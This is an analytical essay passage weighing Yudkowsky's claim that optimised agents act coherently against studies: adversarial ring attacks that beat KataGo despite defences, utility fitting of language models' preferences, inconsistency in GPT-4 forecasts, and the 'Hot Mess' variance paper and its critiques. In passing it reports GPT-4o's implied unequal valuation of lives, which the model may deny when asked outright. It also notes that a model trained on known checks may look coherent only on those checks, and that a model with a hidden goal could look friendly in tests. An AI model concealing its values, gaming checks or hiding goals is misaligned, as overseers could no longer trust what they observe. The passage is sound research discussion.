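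The Go results test a step in Yudkowsky's argument, that if a human can predict a large mistake, a sufficiently optimised agent will already have stopped making it. They don't test coherence in the strict sense. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker, but this is a cycle of who beats whom, as in rock-paper-scissors, and not a cycle of preferences. KataGo's confidence doesn't show that it can be Dutch-booked either, because a forecaster's probabilities can be badly wrong and still add up correctly.

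Wang and colleagues similarly expected KataGo's training to have removed any weakness that was easy to discover. The ring trick was hard to find, though it is easy to avoid and to copy, and they knew of nobody who had used it in the three years since KataGo's release. After they published it, anyone who studied their games could predict the mistake and cause it.

It has also been hard to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions in which the trick was already under way. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

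- KataGo's strongest network of May 2024, after more than a year of this training, lost 56% of games to a new version of the ring trick, even when it examined 65,536 positions per move.
- A version that went through nine rounds of attack and defence learned to beat every attacker it had trained against. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, then won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move.
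- A program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, also lost to ring attacks.

The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in ways that hardly matter to a human defender. One of Tseng and colleagues' standards for a robust program is that nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. All of the defended programs failed this standard, which is close to Yudkowsky's forecast.

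A defender of the forecast has two good replies. First, KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, and Arbital had already allowed for a kind of optimisation that produces a very capable agent but overlooks a particular flaw. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that self-play is the cause, having ruled out the type of network. Second, KataGo's network stays fixed while people attack it, whereas a person who kept losing the same way would try something else. The experiments don't test an agent that can study its own losses and change itself, which is the kind Omohundro and Yudkowsky had in mind.

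But these replies make the forecast harder to test. If supporters take every predictable mistake to mean only that the agent wasn't optimised enough, no result could count against the forecast. KataGo met the most natural standard for enough optimisation, which is being far better than humans at the task. Supporters who want a stricter standard should state it before the next test.

### Do language models have utility functions?

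Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two of these descriptions, in both orders, and made it answer "A" or "B". They then combined the answers for each pair into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other.

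They then looked for utilities that would explain these probabilities. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, μ, with a variance of σ². The probability of preferring x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the parrot has a mean of 1, another outcome has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. If no set of means and variances comes close to the observed choices, the preferences aren't coherent in this sense.

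Models that scored higher on a general-knowledge test made choices that fitted utilities described better. They also had fewer circular preferences. A model that chose at random between each pair would have circular preferences in 25% of groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in less than 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

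These trends are in the direction Yudkowsky expects. Shah's construction would not guarantee them, because Mazeika and colleagues chose the outcomes before they saw the answers. But the method is better at finding a stable ranking than at detecting inconsistencies in a model's answers.

The main difficulty is that a model's answers vary with the wording of the question, including the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately average over both orders for this reason. But if a model always picks whichever option comes first, it will appear to choose each option 50% of the time, which looks like perfect indifference. Averaging is reasonable for measuring what the model favours overall, but a trader who could choose the order of the options would find the model much less coherent.

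The utilities that "Utility Engineering" fitted to GPT-4o's choices imply that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The paper adds that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright. An observer who asked only that question would attribute a different utility function to it.

Forcing a choice also makes preferential gaps hard to detect. Larger models gave more decisive answers, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of growing completeness. But a 50% split between two options could reflect either indifference or a gap. Thornley's method of adding a dollar to one option would distinguish them. The models were also choosing between descriptions, with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show whether they would avoid dominated strategies in trades where they could lose something they prefer to keep.

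### Forecasts that don't fit together

Two of the models that Fluri and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, made forecasts about events up to 2050. Nobody could yet check whether the forecasts were right, but some were inconsistent with each other. The last two columns of the table show how often each model's answers broke a rule badly.

| Rule | What counts as a bad violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
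|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Off by more than 20 points | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | A difference of more than 20 points | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities, such as sporting records, can move in only one direction | Forecasts noticeably out of order (rank correlation with the right order below 0.6) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's rule | Two ways of calculating the chance of both events differ by more than 4 points | 68.6% | 58.8% |

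The last row looks worst partly because Fluri and colleagues take a square root when they measure violations of Bayes's rule, which makes their threshold much stricter there. But they used the same threshold for both models, and GPT-4 improved least on this rule. Randomness wasn't the main cause of the violations. When the researchers repeated a question word for word, the variation in answers accounted for less than a fifth of the bad violations they had found by rewording.

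Reducing GPT-4's violations of one rule didn't reduce its violations of the others. Telling GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together reduced its bad violations of the first rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations from rewording rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Violations of Bayes's rule also rose, though only by five cases out of 51. Training a model to pass known checks may therefore make it look coherent only on those checks.

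These violations were predictable enough that anyone who had seen the table could have bet on GPT-4 failing the next test of Bayes's rule. But the result is weak evidence about highly optimised agents, because these models date from 2023 and each answer came from a separate conversation. The model had no access to its earlier answers, so it couldn't check new ones against them. A bookmaker would find it harder to exploit a single agent that keeps a record of its prices.

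Testing Yudkowsky's forecast about "large" violations requires a way to compare their sizes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures a violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from it. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The trader makes rival forecasts that obey the rules of probability and earns the difference between the two scores.

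The agent in the earlier ticket example gave A a probability of 60%, B a probability of 70% if A happens, and both together only 20%. The trader's best reply is about 52%, 58% and 30%. If A and B both happen, the trader loses about 0.15 on the first forecast and 0.19 on the second, but gains 0.40 on the third. The total profit is about 0.06, and it is the same if only A happens or if A doesn't happen. Against the agent that gave heads 60% and tails 70%, the same method makes the trader certain to profit by about 0.10. On this scale, the coin forecasts are more incoherent than the ticket forecasts, although the trader's profit depends on the choice of scoring rule.

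### Two meanings of "incoherence"

A 2026 paper linked to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word "incoherence" for something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another:

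error = bias² + variance

Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose several programs have to guess a number, and the right answer is 10.

| Guesses | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

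For multiple-choice questions they use a version of this formula for probabilities, but the idea is the same.

This has little to do with violating expected utility. The diner with circular tastes could pay the cook a penny in the same way every evening, which would be a dominated strategy even though the behaviour had no variance. Conversely, an agent that is indifferent between two toppings can choose at random without violating any axiom. One commenter on LessWrong pointed out that random play is often the best strategy in games, so a perfect player could score as incoherent on this measure. That is a good reason not to apply the measure to games, but it doesn't affect the paper's main tests, most of which have a fixed right answer.

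The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and safety questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, which Hägele and colleagues call their most robust finding. The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions, but on the hardest questions its share stayed the same or rose. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but an agent can't do this with irreversible actions such as deleting a file.

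### The dispute over the Hot Mess paper

RobertM's LessWrong post of 4 February 2026, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper defined incoherence technically and then drew conclusions that depend on the word's ordinary meaning. Under the technical definition, a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent although it almost never goes wrong, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent.

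In the comments on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". In another reply, a member of the team apologised for a hastily written blog post but defended the paper, arguing that two of its three types of experiment on size showed smarter systems making more erratic errors.

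RobertM is right that this evidence is weak. One of those two experiments was a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. In the other, researchers trained small models to imitate a simple optimisation procedure. The remaining experiment, on ordinary language models, had mixed results. RobertM notes that in another family, Gemma 3, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of general-knowledge questions. The results on size therefore don't support a confident forecast that much more capable systems will be either erratic or coherent.

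The finding about long reasoning is stronger, but its cause is uncertain. Harder questions take longer and produce more mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more erratic, with about the same accuracy. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern may come from the questions rather than the models, because a short argument might plausibly support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that erratic errors can have several causes, each of which needs a different remedy.

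One critic, RobertM, also worried that a model with a hidden goal could look erratic but friendly during testing. The team replied that such a model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its errors would count as bias. That reply is correct only if the model acts on its hidden goal during the test.

Even if erratic errors become more common on long tasks, this wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's forecast. He claims only that we won't be able to predict specific mistakes, and nobody can predict which way a random error will go. But such errors would make his advice to treat such an agent as coherent less useful, because an observer who followed it would be unprepared for how the agent fails.

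The paper also leaves open whether erratic agents would lose anything to a money pump. Suppose one agent picks a favourite topping at random each evening and keeps it until the food arrives, while another picks a new favourite after each of the cook's offers. Both will end up with different toppings on different evenings, but only the second can pay a penny to swap its mushroom slice for pineapple and then swap back. The measure doesn't distinguish between them because it compares the results of separate attempts, not the choices within one.
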